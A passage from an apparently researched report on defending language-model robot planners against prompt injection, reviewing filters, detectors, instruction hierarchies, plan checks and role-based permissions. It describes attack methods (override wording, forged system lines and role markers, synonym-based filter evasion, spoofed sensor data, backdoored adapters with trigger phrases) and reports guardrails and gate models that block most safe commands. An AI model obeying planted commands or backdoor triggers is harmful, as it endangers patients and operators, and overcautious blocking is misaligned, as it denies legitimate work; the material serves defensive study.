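The researchers also tested a copy of Qwen with its safety training removed. It stopped about as often as the original (14.5% of trials versus 13.8%), so in Qwen at least, the weakness comes from the model's general tendency to follow instructions. They recommend checking voices before speech is converted to text, or using hardware interlocks and other safety programs outside the model, though they tested none of these.

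### Why a written label is not authentication

Steinberg and Gal also tested three ways of giving the model the operator's words. In the first, the operator and everyone else shared a single audio transcript. In the second, the transcript labelled the operator's speech "verified" and the attacker's "unknown", as if an earlier program had recognised the voices. In the third, the operator typed instructions and only other people's speech appeared in the transcript. The percentages of hard stops below are lower than those above because they cover all 15 warnings and all seven prompts.

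| Model | Shared transcript | Labelled transcript | Operator types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 8.1% | 10.4% | 3.9% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 6.7% | 6.5% | 2.2% |
| InternVL3.5 | 11.8% | 4.9% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3-VL | 12.2% | 14.0% | 3.0% |

The labels were accurate but clearly helped only InternVL. Gemini and Qwen stopped slightly more often with them. Giving the operator a separate channel worked better on every model. Steinberg and Gal suggest that models give special weight to text marked as audio, but the attack was marked as audio in all three arrangements. A simpler explanation is that the models discounted stray speech more readily when the operator's orders arrived through a separate channel.

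The model couldn't apply the policy of obeying only a registered voice, because it had only a transcript and no voice to compare with the registered one. Authentication needs evidence that an impostor can't easily supply, such as the sound of a voice or a secret key, and a program that checks that evidence. The word "verified" in a transcript may record the result of such a check, but anyone who can write in the transcript could have added it.

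A false label can strongly sway a model's answers. Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, asked eight models trivia questions and then added a note attributing a wrong answer to a "verified source". In seven of the models, the note changed between 45% and 88% of the answers that had been correct. In the five open-weight models, which anyone can download, a hesitantly worded note changed the fewest answers and one citing a "verified" source changed the most, although no source existed in either case.

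Labels that mark parts of a prompt have the same weakness. Ye and colleagues used probes to show that writing style outweighed tags. They report that a passage's position, or a sentence stating whose words follow, can also mislead a model about who is speaking. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) cites attacks that forged role markers so that text from a tool appeared to come from someone with more authority.

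Software outside the model can control who writes directives. In *Structured Authority Injection*, Tran, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a server that accepts directives only from a supervisor's interface, checks their format and places them at the start of every prompt. The planner can read the directives but can't change them. The team tested this on nine models and eight planning problems with simulated robots, but didn't test any attacks. In one problem, GPT-OSS-20B went from completing none of the work to all of it, but when an urgent task arrived late, a model called ASI1 fell from 80% to none. A hospital using such a server could be confident that its staff had written a directive, but the planner might still not follow it.

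### The argument that models have no firm boundary

In the post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that these failures follow from how language models work. A model predicts the next token from all the text so far, without separating instructions from data. Marking data, detecting attacks and training models to favour instructions are all attempts "to overlay a concept" of that separation on a technology that lacks it. David C therefore wants ordinary programs to limit the model's actions, and advises designers to reconsider using a language model if they can't accept the remaining risk.

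The post recommends that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's, a rule that came out of an exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Taken literally, the rule would stop the hospital robot from delivering anything once it had read an anonymous notice. A robot that has to read its surroundings would need a more selective version, perhaps one that lets it finish the delivery but not change the destination.

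If David C is right, no prompt can guarantee that a model will ignore planted commands. But David C accepts that some techniques make attacks harder, and developers can still make models obey planted commands less often, though how much less often depends largely on training.

### Training models to rank instructions

OpenAI researchers proposed training models on an instruction hierarchy in 2024. The current version ranks the system message first, then the application's developer, then the user, and finally the results of tools such as web searches. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the rule by narrowing down a set of acceptable responses. If B<sub>i−1</sub> is the set that the higher-ranking sources allow and C<sub>i</sub> is the set that satisfies the next source, then:

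B<sub>i</sub> = B<sub>i−1</sub> ∩ C<sub>i</sub> if the two sets overlap; otherwise B<sub>i</sub> = B<sub>i−1</sub>

The model follows a lower-ranking instruction only if doing so doesn't break a higher-ranking one. If a staff member specifies Station 101 and a tool result specifies 103, the model should keep to 101.

This rule has two problems for robots. First, a planted order for an additional action may not conflict with anything, so the rule would allow it unless a higher-ranking instruction forbids extra actions. The kitchen robot described earlier sometimes completed both its own task and the attacker's. Second, the ranking depends on where developers put the robot's observations. In the 2024 mobile-robot study, the camera image and the operator's instruction were in the same user message, so ranking by message type would give a printed sign the same authority as the operator.

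Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5 Mini with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good responses. The tasks were simple, such as keeping a PIN secret or including a given word, so when the model failed, it had usually obeyed the wrong source. A second model wrote conflicting instructions and revised them after seeing how GPT-5 Mini responded. The training also included harmless requests that looked forbidden, to keep GPT-5 Mini from refusing everything suspicious.

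A perfect score on a fixed set of attacks is weak evidence that a model will resist attackers who can keep trying. Training raised the model's score from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's internal prompt-injection test, which uses fixed attacks. The researchers then paid 127 people to attack the model and revise their attempts. These attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model, 11.7% against the trained one, and 7.1% when the researchers added a second check on the trained model's responses. When the researchers trained another model to attack the defended one, the attacker's success rate started low and rose during training.

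Guo and colleagues also tried prompt defences on both versions. Repeating the higher-ranking instruction after the untrusted text made the original model more robust but slightly less capable. The prompt and output defences they tried on the trained model added little robustness and reduced its ability more, and some made it less robust.

*IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) compared 32 model configurations, none of them controlling robots. In one part of the test, a tool result contained an instruction that the user had not authorised. The table shows how often models kept to the user's requirements as the system prompt gave stronger warnings about tool results.

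| Model | No warning | Brief warning | Detailed warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | 31.0% | 63.7% | 88.9% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 31.6% | 31.1% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 3 235B | 5.4% | 5.1% | 5.5% |
| Average of all 32 | 63.4% | 69.3% | 76.2% |

Grok and Nova scored almost the same without a warning, but only Grok improved much with one. A hospital therefore can't assume that a prompt that worked with one planner will protect another. Claude's perfect score is strong evidence of progress, but it too comes from tests using attacks written in advance.

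The models followed some rules less reliably than others. When the system prompt banned all tool calls and a user's request conflicted with it, they obeyed the ban only 53.2% of the time on average. A language model moves a robot through tool calls, so forbidding movement in the prompt would be a poor substitute for a program that blocks those calls.

Ranking instructions also does little about false statements. Kumar and Chopra point out that this kind of training deals with which instructions a model follows, while their experiments concern which claims it accepts. A false notice that Station 101 has closed may contain no instruction, but a planner that believes it may still choose Station 103 while trying to carry out the nurse's request.

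## How well do filters and second-model checks work?

A planner may follow instructions planted in the text it receives, regardless of its prompt, so developers also add separate checks. A filter inspects text before it reaches the planner, and a plan check inspects the proposed plan before it is sent to the robot. Either can use fixed rules, a second language model or both. These checks can catch attacks that succeed against the planner, but they also miss some attacks, block some legitimate work and delay the robot.

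### A two-stage filter

Dorzhiev (2026), in *RIPA*, combined rules and a model in one filter, which calls the model only when the rules find something suspicious. The robot in this study can drive to two places, zone A and zone B, and the filter handles each message as follows:

1. A program searches the message for words and formatting typical of attacks, and checks whether it names both zones.
2. If the message names both zones, the program blocks it at once.
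3. If the message matches any other rule, the program marks it suspect and sends it to the second model, which classifies it as safe or malicious.
4. If no rule matches, the program marks the message clean and passes it directly to the planner.

Any error during the second model's check also blocks the message, which engineers call failing closed. An attacker therefore can't get a suspect message through by crashing the second model, but an outage would block any legitimate command that the rules had marked suspect.

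### Five planners and three attacks

The robot was a simulated TurtleBot3 Waffle, a small wheeled research robot running ROS 2. Its camera captured a label on an object, and text-recognition software read the label. The planner then output the name of an action, which another program converted into a velocity. The legitimate task was to drive to zone A, and an attack succeeded if the robot drove to zone B.

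Dorzhiev wrote three hostile messages. One openly told the planner to ignore its earlier instructions, another presented the new order as a separate line from the system, and the third imitated the markers that separate parts of a model's prompt. Each message went to each of five models 100 times, with no filter. The table lists the models by size in parameters, the numbers a model learns in training.

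| Model | Parameters | Open override | False system line | Imitation markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3n-E4B | about 4 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 7 billion | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B | 8 billion | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 284 billion | 99% | 93% | 61% |

Model size did not predict resistance. The smallest model and the 70-billion-parameter Llama obeyed every attack, while the smaller Llama completely resisted the open override. Dorzhiev suspects that the two models that resisted the open override had learned to distrust override wording, which the other two attacks avoided, but did not test this. Size may still have an effect, because the comparison includes only one model of each size and the models come from different families with different training. The results do show that a large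 model can be vulnerable to every attack tested.

Testing each condition only five times can also easily give misleading results. With five runs, every result looked like either 0% or 100%, and DeepSeek appeared to obey the imitation markers every time. Over 100 runs, it obeyed them 61% of the time (95% confidence interval 51% to 71%). If the runs are independent, an attack that succeeds 61% of the time will succeed in all five runs of a test about one time in twelve (0.61⁵ ≈ 0.08).

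The 61% attack success rate may be too low, because Dorzhiev counted a run as a failed attack if DeepSeek's server took more than eight seconds to answer. This happened in 15% of these runs. Among the runs that finished, about 72% of the attacks succeeded.

The other four models gave the same answer all 100 times, so more runs would not have changed their results. The researcher had set every model to choose its most likely next token, so the variation in DeepSeek's answers came mostly from the servers. A hundred runs precisely measure the effect of one message, but not of the other messages an attacker could write.

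### What got past the filter

The filter reduced the average attack success rate across the five models and three attacks from 83.5% to 0%, as expected when the rules already cover those attack patterns.

Dorzhiev then wrote 19 new messages that used synonyms, disguised spelling, claims of authority, plausible business reasons or false statements about a package's location, and tested each one against the filter 30 times, with the 70-billion-parameter Llama as planner. The robot drove to zone B in 58 of the 570 trials, or 10.2%.

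| Outcome | Messages |
|---|---|
| The two-zone rule blocked the message | 9 |
| The rules marked it suspect and the second model blocked it | 5 |
| The rules passed it as clean and the robot usually or always obeyed | 2 |
| The rules passed it as clean but the planner still chose zone A | 3 |

Two messages produced all 58 successes, one working in 30 of 30 trials and the other in 28. Someone who had found either message could redirect this robot almost every time. The 10.2% average depends on which 19 messages were tested, so it doesn't measure an attacker's chance of success. The filter passed five of the 19 messages (26%), and the planner happened not to follow three of those five. Dorzhiev warns against relying on that kind of luck.

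All five of these messages had passed the first stage as clean, so the second model never received them. The second model blocked every message that did reach it, so the filter's success depended on the first stage's list of suspicious words and patterns. Adding the missing words would stop one of the two successful messages, but an attacker could then look for another synonym. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes defending with detectors that inspect content as hard in general, because the attacker can always adapt to the latest version.

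The system would be safer if the first stage cleared only messages that match a known form of command and sent everything else to the second model. More messages would then have to wait for a model's answer, and nobody has shown that this model would have recognised the two that got through. Dorzhiev instead proposes a third stage that compares a message's meaning with known attacks, but has not yet built it.

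The two-zone rule did most of the blocking. An earlier test with a simplified first stage put the success rate at 52.6%. The corrected figure of 10.2% comes from the filter's actual code, whose two-zone rule stops every message that gives a business reason for the change. But this rule suits only a robot whose legitimate commands each name a single place. It would block the hospital's ordinary request, which names both Pharmacy Desk A and Nurse Station 101.

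The test for false alarms could not have revealed this problem because each of its 20 harmless commands named only one zone. The filter blocked none of them, but 20 commands are too few to rule out an occasional false alarm, which could matter for a robot that receives hundreds of commands a day.

### Speech and false sensor data

Rules that look for exact formatting can also miss spoken attacks, because transcription can remove the formatting while the planner can still recover the message's meaning. Dorzhiev turned the three attacks into synthetic speech and ran them through transcription software. The transcript of the message with imitation markers had a word error rate of 92% and lost the markers' punctuation. DeepSeek still obeyed it in 29 of 30 runs, and the remaining run timed out.

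An attacker could bypass the filter entirely by faking range-sensor data. A program sorts 360 distance readings into eight directions, describes each direction as clear or close, and adds the description to the planner's system prompt. The attacker, who has access to the robot's internal network, publishes false readings. DeepSeek acted on them in all 90 runs. It turned away from an imaginary obstacle in front, and it stopped when every direction appeared blocked. It also stopped when every direction except straight ahead appeared blocked.

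The filter could not stop this attack because it inspected only text from labels and speech. Extending it to the sensor description would probably help little, since the description contains distances and no suspicious words. Dorzhiev expected a 100% success rate because nothing in the system compared the readings with another sensor or with earlier readings. Securing the robot's ROS 2 messages so that unauthorised programs cannot publish range data would block this particular route.

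An attacker with the access needed to falsify sensor readings could have sent velocity commands instead, but false readings are harder to notice afterwards because in the log the robot appears to respond sensibly to obstacles. Designers who rely on a filter need to list every source that contributes to the prompt, including those that never carry sentences, such as sensors, and decide what will check each one.

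### Trained detectors on unfamiliar text

Developers can also replace keyword rules with a detector, a small model trained to recognise injected text. A detector's score on a public test may be a poor predictor of how well it works in a particular system. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) compared 15 detectors on text that software agents receive from their tools, such as calendar entries and customer records. Liu collected harmless examples by replaying correct sequences of tool calls with no attacker present, then repeated the sequences with planted instructions.

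The table shows the share of attacks that two of the detectors caught with thresholds set to allow false alarms on 1% of harmless text. BIPIA is a collection of emails, tables and code with planted instructions. AgentDojo and τ-bench simulate agents using tools.

| Detector | BIPIA | AgentDojo | τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 95.1% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| Horizon-Labs | 37.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

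PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, while Horizon-Labs's developers trained their detector on text resembling an agent's inputs. Liu concludes that a detector works best on text similar in form to its training data. Training on the same attack sentences in another form did not help PIGuard find them.

False alarms add up over a task. At its normal threshold, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless tool outputs, but 59.8% of tasks contained at least one flagged output and would have stopped. Liu also gave two general-purpose models the user's request along with each tool output. The models caught between 54% and 78% of attacks on the two agent tests, fewer than the best detector.

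None of these systems controlled a robot, and a robot's camera text and sensor descriptions look even less like emails. A hospital would therefore need to test a detector on text recorded from its own robots, with and without planted instructions.

### Stopping attacks without stopping work

A check can achieve an excellent security score by blocking nearly everything. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared six guardrails, which are checks placed around a planner, on a simulated household robot. They tested 300 dangerous instructions, disguised by five jailbreak methods, and 300 safe ones. The results show the drawbacks of different kinds of check, but they do not measure protection against a planted notice, because the attacks came through the user's instruction and were meant to cause physical harm. The table gives results for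 three guardrails with GPT-4o as planner.

| Guardrail | How it decides | Attacks that caused harm | Safe instructions blocked | Time spent checking per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 47.7% | | |
| AgentSpec | Fixed rules | 35.6% | 3.4% | about 0 s |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision (instruction only) | One specially trained model | 20.1% | 2.7% | under 1 s |
| RoboSafe | Rules, with a model examining every action | 5.8% | 91.0% | 22.8 s |

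RoboSafe allowed the least harm, but it intervened on 92.8% of attacks and 91.0% of safe instructions, so it barely distinguished between them. The robot completed 11.3% of its safe tasks with RoboSafe and 64.8% with no guardrail. Llama Guard blocked far fewer safe instructions and still more than halved the harm.

Llama Guard missed 40.0% of attacks when it was given only the instruction, and 54.5% when it was also given the robot's camera image. Wang and colleagues suggest that a picture full of ordinary household objects makes a dangerous instruction seem less alarming. Designers can't assume that a second model will judge better with more information.

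General-purpose models can also be too cautious to act as a gate. In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash to authorise a command, reject it or ask a person for more information. Neither authorised any unsafe commands, but GPT-4o authorised only 51.8% of the safe ones and Gemini 12.0%. Both models responded to most of the remaining safe commands by asking a person for more information.

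In the team's own system, SafeGate, a model lists the possible hazards and missing information, but fixed rules turn that list into a decision. SafeGate authorised 92.8% of safe commands and no unsafe ones. The test concerned dangerous or unclear commands, not injections, and the same researchers designed both the system and the test. Still, the comparison suggests that a model can be more useful for describing the problems with a command than for deciding whether to authorise it.

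### Comparing a command with the request

A check on the planner's output can catch a bad command regardless of how it arose. Some of the evidence comes from research on backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model during training and that a particular trigger later activates. Prompt injection, by contrast, leaves the model itself unchanged. Filtering out injected instructions would not remove a backdoor, because the trigger can be a harmless phrase in a legitimate request.

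*From Prompt to Physical Action* (Xie and Wei-Kocsis, 2026) studies an attack in which the attacker distributes a compromised adapter, a small add-on that customises a language model, and a robot developer unknowingly installs it. The researchers trained adapters for four models on about 500 normal examples and 300 poisoned ones. The adapters were meant to make the planner turn the robot left whenever a request contained the trigger phrase, whatever the user had asked.

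The attack's success depended on which stage of the model's output the poisoned examples altered. Some examples taught the model to write the wrong instruction in plain English, before converting it into a structured command. The model usually went back to the user's real request when it wrote the structured command, so the robot moved correctly. Examples that taught the model to write the wrong structured command directly succeeded on an average of 83% of triggered requests, in tests that included simulation and a real robot car. On requests without the trigger, the robot moved correctly more than 93% of the time, so ordinary testing would probably not have exposed the backdoor.

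Xie and Wei-Kocsis inserted a second, unpoisoned model between the planner and the controller. It compared each proposed command with the user's request and blocked the command if the two did not match. The attack success rate fell from 83% to about 20%, with little change in accuracy on normal requests. The time from request to movement rose from under one second to eight or nine seconds, excluding one model with unstable response times.

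The same comparison could catch some injections. If a nurse asks for medicine to go to Station 101 and a notice diverts it to Station 103, a second model that receives the request but not the notice could detect the mismatch. A similar check sharply reduced the success of the printed notes that Samarakoon and colleagues tested. The comparison does not help when a visitor gives the order directly, because the visitor's order is then the request and the command matches it.

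Matching commands to requests is also harder for real errands than for these tests. Xie and Wei-Kocsis used simple movements such as going forward or turning, where a wrong command plainly contradicts the request. A delivery involves opening doors, waiting and taking detours that the nurse never mentioned. A strict check would block many of these actions, while a lenient one might accept an extra stop added by an attacker.

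### Judging a whole plan

*PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a second model could find harmful actions hidden in longer household plans. The researchers began with 750 harmless plans and inserted actions from 91 harmful sequences, such as putting detergent in a glass and later pouring it into a coffee maker. In the harder plans, at least five ordinary steps separated the harmful ones. Because the researchers altered the plans directly, the test measures how well a model judges a bad plan, whether it came from an injection, a backdoor or a planner's mistake.

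In the simplest method, the second model judged the complete plan at once. The table gives the precision and recall of six models used this way.

| Second model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 92.9% | 95.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.2% | 94.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96.3% | 85.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92.4% | 78.7% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 91.4% | 53.2% |
| Phi-4 | 90.3% | 50.7% |

All six were usually right when they flagged a plan as harmful, but the last two missed nearly half of the harmful plans. Size was again a poor predictor of performance, as Mixtral, one of the largest open models in the test, did little better than the compact Phi-4. Altaweel and colleagues think training for safety and step-by-step reasoning may explain the differences, though they could not examine how the companies had trained the models.

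The PROTEA method checks a plan one action at a time. It first cuts the description of the room down to the objects that the plan uses. Each time the second model accepts an action, another model call updates the description, so later checks can account for changes such as detergent in a glass. The method helped the three weaker models find more harmful plans, especially when the harmful actions were far apart.

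The stronger models became worse. Grok's recall hardly changed, but its precision fell from 92.9% to 68.9%, so almost a third of its alarms were false. GPT-OSS-120B's precision fell from 96.3% to 75.4%. When checking single actions, these models flagged walking towards a bin or switching on a second light as signs of an attack. A developer would therefore have to choose the method for each model and retest the two together after replacing either.

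Altaweel and colleagues give no figures for delay, but checking each step requires two model calls for every accepted action, so a ten-step plan could need 20 calls. Cardenas and colleagues measured one to three seconds per response for robot planners. At that rate, 20 calls would take 20 to 60 seconds if they ran one after another.

Such delays may be acceptable before a delivery begins, but the robot must wait again whenever the planner changes the plan. Even one model is too slow for urgent decisions. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) reports that language models controlling a humanoid typically take 1.3 to 5.9 seconds to respond, while the safety window is half a second.

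PROTEA gives the second model the plan, the possible actions and a description of the room, but not the user's request. Every model tested performed worst on plans that lose important items, such as by throwing keys or a phone in the bin. Each action in such a plan looks ordinary, and the harm depends on what the owner wants. A plan that leaves a medicine package at the wrong nurse station would be hard to judge for the same reason.

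## What do role-based permissions limit?

Role-based access control limits what a misled planner can make the robot do. A program looks up who is making a request and what that person's job allows, and refuses everything else. Unlike filters and second models, the program doesn't judge whether a message or a plan looks like an attack, and it can't tell whether someone has misled the planner.

### Users, roles and permissions

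In *Role-Based Access Controls*, Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992) proposed roles as an alternative to discretionary access control, in which anyone who controls a file can share access to it. They argued that discretionary control suits few companies or public bodies, because the organisation, not its staff, owns the information. In a hospital, a doctor may prescribe medicine but may not pass that power to a nurse, and a pharmacist may dispense drugs but not prescribe them. An administrator therefore sets the permissions for each role and assigns people to roles, following the organisation's policy.

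Ferraiolo and Kuhn set out three rules:

1. A person can carry out an action only while using some role, called the active role.
2. The active role must be one that the administrator has authorised for that person.
3. The person can carry out an action only if the administrator has authorised it for the active role.

If AR(s) is the active role of person s, and TA(r) is the set of actions authorised for role r, the third rule is:

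s can execute t ⇒ t ∈ TA(AR(s))

Holding the permission is necessary for an action, but other rules may still forbid it. For example, a trainee supervisor may have the supervisor's role with extra restrictions. Similarly, a robot can block a permitted movement because a patient is in the way.

The actions in these rules are whole procedures, each tied to the data it uses. A bank teller entering a deposit and an accounting supervisor correcting one need the same access to the same files, but they run different procedures. Robot permissions need the same distinction, because a medicine delivery and a technician's test drive both send velocity messages to the wheels, and a permission to "send velocities" would allow both.

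Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, let a person hold several roles and use only some of them at a time. Each session belongs to one user, who activates a subset of the roles that he or she holds. If PA is the list that pairs permissions with roles, the permissions available in session s are:

permissions(s) = ⋃<sub>r ∈ roles(s)</sub> { p : (p, r) ∈ PA }

An action is allowed only if at least one active role includes permission for it. This supports least privilege, the principle that people should have no more power than their current work requires. Someone who is both a nurse and a supervisor can make deliveries as a nurse and activate the supervisor's role only when necessary.

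Sandhu and colleagues also describe role hierarchies, in which a senior role inherits the permissions of a junior one. A physician, for instance, has all the permissions of a health-care provider, plus others.

Other constraints enforce separation of duties, which divides a sensitive job so that nobody can complete it alone. In Ferraiolo and Kuhn's example, a static rule stops anyone from holding both the role that initiates payments and the role that authorises them. A dynamic rule lets one person hold both roles but not authorise a payment they initiated. Sandhu and colleagues warn that such rules fail if one person has two accounts.

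According to NIST's history of role-based access control, Sandhu, Ferraiolo and Kuhn combined their models in 2000, and the result became an American industry standard in 2004.

### A permission table for the hospital robot

The table below gives an invented example of hospital permissions. The supervisor role inherits the nurse role's permissions, while the technician role is separate. "Yes" means that the role holds the permission, so a successful injection in that role's session could use it too.

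| Action | Visitor | Nurse | Supervisor | Technician |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask where the robot is | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stop the robot | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Send a package to a nurse station | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Unlock the medicine compartment | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cancel or redirect someone else's delivery | No | No | Yes | No |
| Record video | No | No | Yes | No |
| Steer the robot by remote control | No | No | No | Yes |
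| Raise the speed limit | No | No | No | Yes |
| Actions an injection could reach | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

If the planner reads a planted notice during a nurse's session and proposes recording video or raising the speed limit, the gate looks up the nurse's role and blocks the proposal. The notice's wording can't sway the gate, which doesn't take the notice as input.

If the notice instead sends the package to Station 103, the gate accepts the command, because Station 103 is a nurse station and the nurse may send packages to nurse stations. A program that checks only the role can't tell whether the nurse chose Station 103 or the notice misled the planner. The planner could then unlock the compartment there, which the nurse's role also allows, and leave the medicine with the wrong person.

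The hospital could fix this by narrowing the permission. In Sandhu and colleagues' model, a permission can be as narrow as access to a single field of a single record, so a role could cover only deliveries to Station 101. But the same nurse may need a delivery to Station 103 tomorrow, and an administrator would have to edit the role for every errand. Roles are practical because jobs change slowly. Sandhu and colleagues say their model does not cover controlling sequences of operations, though other controls can build on it. Limiting the robot to one delivery requires a record of the task that the person approved.

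The number of reachable actions is also a poor measure of danger. The nurse and the technician can each reach four actions, but an injection could raise the speed limit only in the technician's session. Every role can stop the robot, since a hospital would want a visitor to be able to stop it in an emergency. Roles therefore don't protect against an attacker who only wants the robot to stop working.

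A notice containing an injection can stay on a wall for days, and the planner may read it during several people's sessions. The most it can do depends on which of those sessions has the most powerful permissions. Supervisors and technicians can reduce the risk by leaving their stronger roles inactive during ordinary errands. This works only if they activate roles through a control separate from the planner, such as a login screen. If the planner could activate roles by calling a function, an injection could make it do so.

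### Why the check belongs outside the planner

The gate needs the requester's role and the list of permissions, and the planner must not be able to change either. If the planner filled in a "role" field whenever it proposed an action, text on a notice could cause it to write "supervisor". The login system should instead pass the requester's identity directly to the gate.

Some designs rely on the language model to enforce permissions, so the same model that reads an attacker's words must also apply the rule against that attacker. In one test in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents* (2026), the model receives a secret, a list of people who may see it, and an instruction to verify each user's identity and role. Unauthorised users then try to persuade the model to reveal the secret. The registered-voice policy that Steinberg and Gal tested also relied on the model for enforcement.

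A model can misapply permissions even when nobody is attacking it. Afroze, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From Intent to Action* with 202 imagined commands to a car's voice assistant. A model received each command along with the speaker's role (driver, passenger, child or unknown), whether the car had authenticated the speaker, the vehicle's state and the available functions. It then chose one of seven responses, such as executing the command, refusing it, asking for confirmation or telling the driver to use the manual controls. The correct response to a request could depend on whether it came from an authenticated driver or a passenger.

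In 161 scenarios, the models should not have executed the command immediately. The table shows how often each model executed these commands anyway, and how often it refused the 41 commands it should have executed.

| Model | Correct responses | Wrongly executed | Wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.1% | 6 of 161 | 17 of 41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.4% | 22 of 161 | 1 of 41 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 2 of 161 | 2 of 41 |
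| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 89.1% | 3 of 161 | 0 of 41 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 88.1% | 2 of 161 | 0 of 41 |

The best models rarely executed a command wrongly, but none avoided it entirely. The conditions were also favourable, because the researchers assumed that the transcript and the speaker's role were accurate, and nobody planted instructions.

Afroze and colleagues also varied the guidance they gave the smallest model. With general advice about vehicle safety, it wrongly executed no commands, but only because it refused all 41 valid ones. With detailed rules about roles and vehicle states, it refused only 17 valid commands but wrongly executed six others.

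The researchers worked out the correct responses from written rules, so ordinary software could apply many of the same rules exactly. A model would still have to interpret the words "unlock all doors", but once it proposed the unlocking function, a program could check the speaker's role and the car's speed. Even if the model had misunderstood the request, the program would check the function the car was about to run. Afroze and colleagues likewise call for an independent layer that checks permissions and vehicle state before any function runs.

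RCAN's *Role-Based Access Control*, part of a communication specification for robots, requires the robot to check the role in each person's login token before any command reaches the driver software. Guests can read the robot's status and chat with it, operators can move it, and administrators can change its configuration. Every robot must obey an emergency stop from any source.

RCAN also covers commands sent through messaging services such as WhatsApp. Software at the point of entry assigns each message a level of authority, called a scope, according to the sender's identity. It blocks unknown senders and normally gives approved ones no more than the "chat" scope. However, the specification's reference list includes navigating to a place under "chat", so a planted notice could redirect a robot working for someone with only this scope. The specification has no test results, so its effect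 on real attacks is unknown.

### What an industrial trial measured

Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether role permissions limit prompt injection on a robot commanded through a language model. The vehicle benchmark comes close, but it tests a model's judgement without an attacker or a moving vehicle. The other relevant trial concerns industrial software.

*Securing AI Agents* (Ganie, 2025) adds three roles to MYWAI, a platform for building AI agents for industry. Administrators manage the system, users build and run agents, and clients have restricted access. After login, the system issues a token containing the person's role, permissions and an expiry time. A program checks each request against the token before the agent handles it, and logs any refusal.

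Ganie tested role-based access control with agents that retrieve manuals, predict equipment failures and answer questions. The trial compared no access control, roles alone, and roles with two-step login, in which a person enters a password and then a temporary code. It included 50 unauthorised requests, such as a client trying to reconfigure an agent, and 30 prompt injections.

| Measure | No control | Roles | Roles and two-step login |
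|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised requests blocked | 0 of 50 | 44 of 50 | 49 of 50 |
| Successful injections | 22 of 30 | 6 of 30 | 1 of 30 |
| Average response time | 32 ms | 41 ms | 55 ms |

The delay is trivial compared with the seconds a planner takes to respond. The security results are harder to interpret, because a program that compares requests with a fixed list should block all 50 unauthorised requests. Six got through when the system checked only roles, and Ganie doesn't explain why. Two-step login stopped five of the six, so perhaps those requests came from people using stolen passwords, whom the system would have treated as the account owners.

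A second login step also can't change how a language model reads text. If it reduced successful injections from six to one, it probably did so by keeping attackers from logging in. With only 30 attempts in each arrangement, the difference could be due to chance. The attacks were hostile queries sent to the agent, so the trial provides little evidence about attacks through a notice that the planner reads while working for an authenticated nurse.

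Ganie's mathematical method for assigning roles has a more basic problem. For each user i, it picks the role r that minimises this sum:

Σ<sub>j ∉ P<sub>r</sub></sub> π<sub>ij</sub>

P<sub>r</sub> is the set of permissions in the role, and π<sub>ij</sub> is the possible loss if the user improperly gains permission j. The sum counts only permissions that the role lacks, so a role with every permission makes it zero. Ganie adds an administrative cost, but that cost is the same however the roles are assigned. Followed literally, the formula would make everyone an administrator, which is the opposite of least privilege. To support least privilege, it would have to count the permissions that a role grants but the job doesn't need. The trial used fixed roles, so this mistake doesn't affect its results.

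### Whose role applies?

A permission table is useful only if the gate can identify who gave each command. That is fairly easy when one person logs in and types, but harder when a robot has an open microphone, which may pick up a nurse, a patient and a television within the same minute.

Some voice assistants use software that detects whether speech is addressed to the device. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (2026) points out that this reduces accidental commands but doesn't authenticate the speaker. A visitor who turns to the robot and gives it an order would pass this check.

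Speaker verification is a separate step in which software compares new speech with voice samples the person recorded earlier. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) warns that the traditional method is sensitive to background noise and to changes in the speaker's condition. A hospital corridor is noisy, and a nurse may have a cold or be wearing a mask. An attacker could also use a recording or a cloned voice. Defences include marking synthetic speech and checking that a live person is speaking, but *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* finds little integrated protection that links a sound's source to the user's authority and the resulting action.

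Even after correctly recognising a voice, a system must still check whether that speaker has permission to give the command. *Voice Agents* (2026) calls recognition "evidence about who spoke" and treats authorisation separately. It adds that on a shared device, one speaker's information can leak into another's conversation unless the designers keep each speaker's information separate.

Such leaks could defeat a role check on the hospital robot. Suppose a nurse starts a delivery, a visitor tells the robot to go to the waiting room instead, and the nurse then says "carry on". If the gate always applies the role of the person who logged in, the visitor gets the nurse's permissions. If it applies the role of the latest speaker, it may refuse the visitor at first. But the visitor's words stay in the conversation, and the planner may act on them once the nurse speaks and the nurse's role applies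 again.

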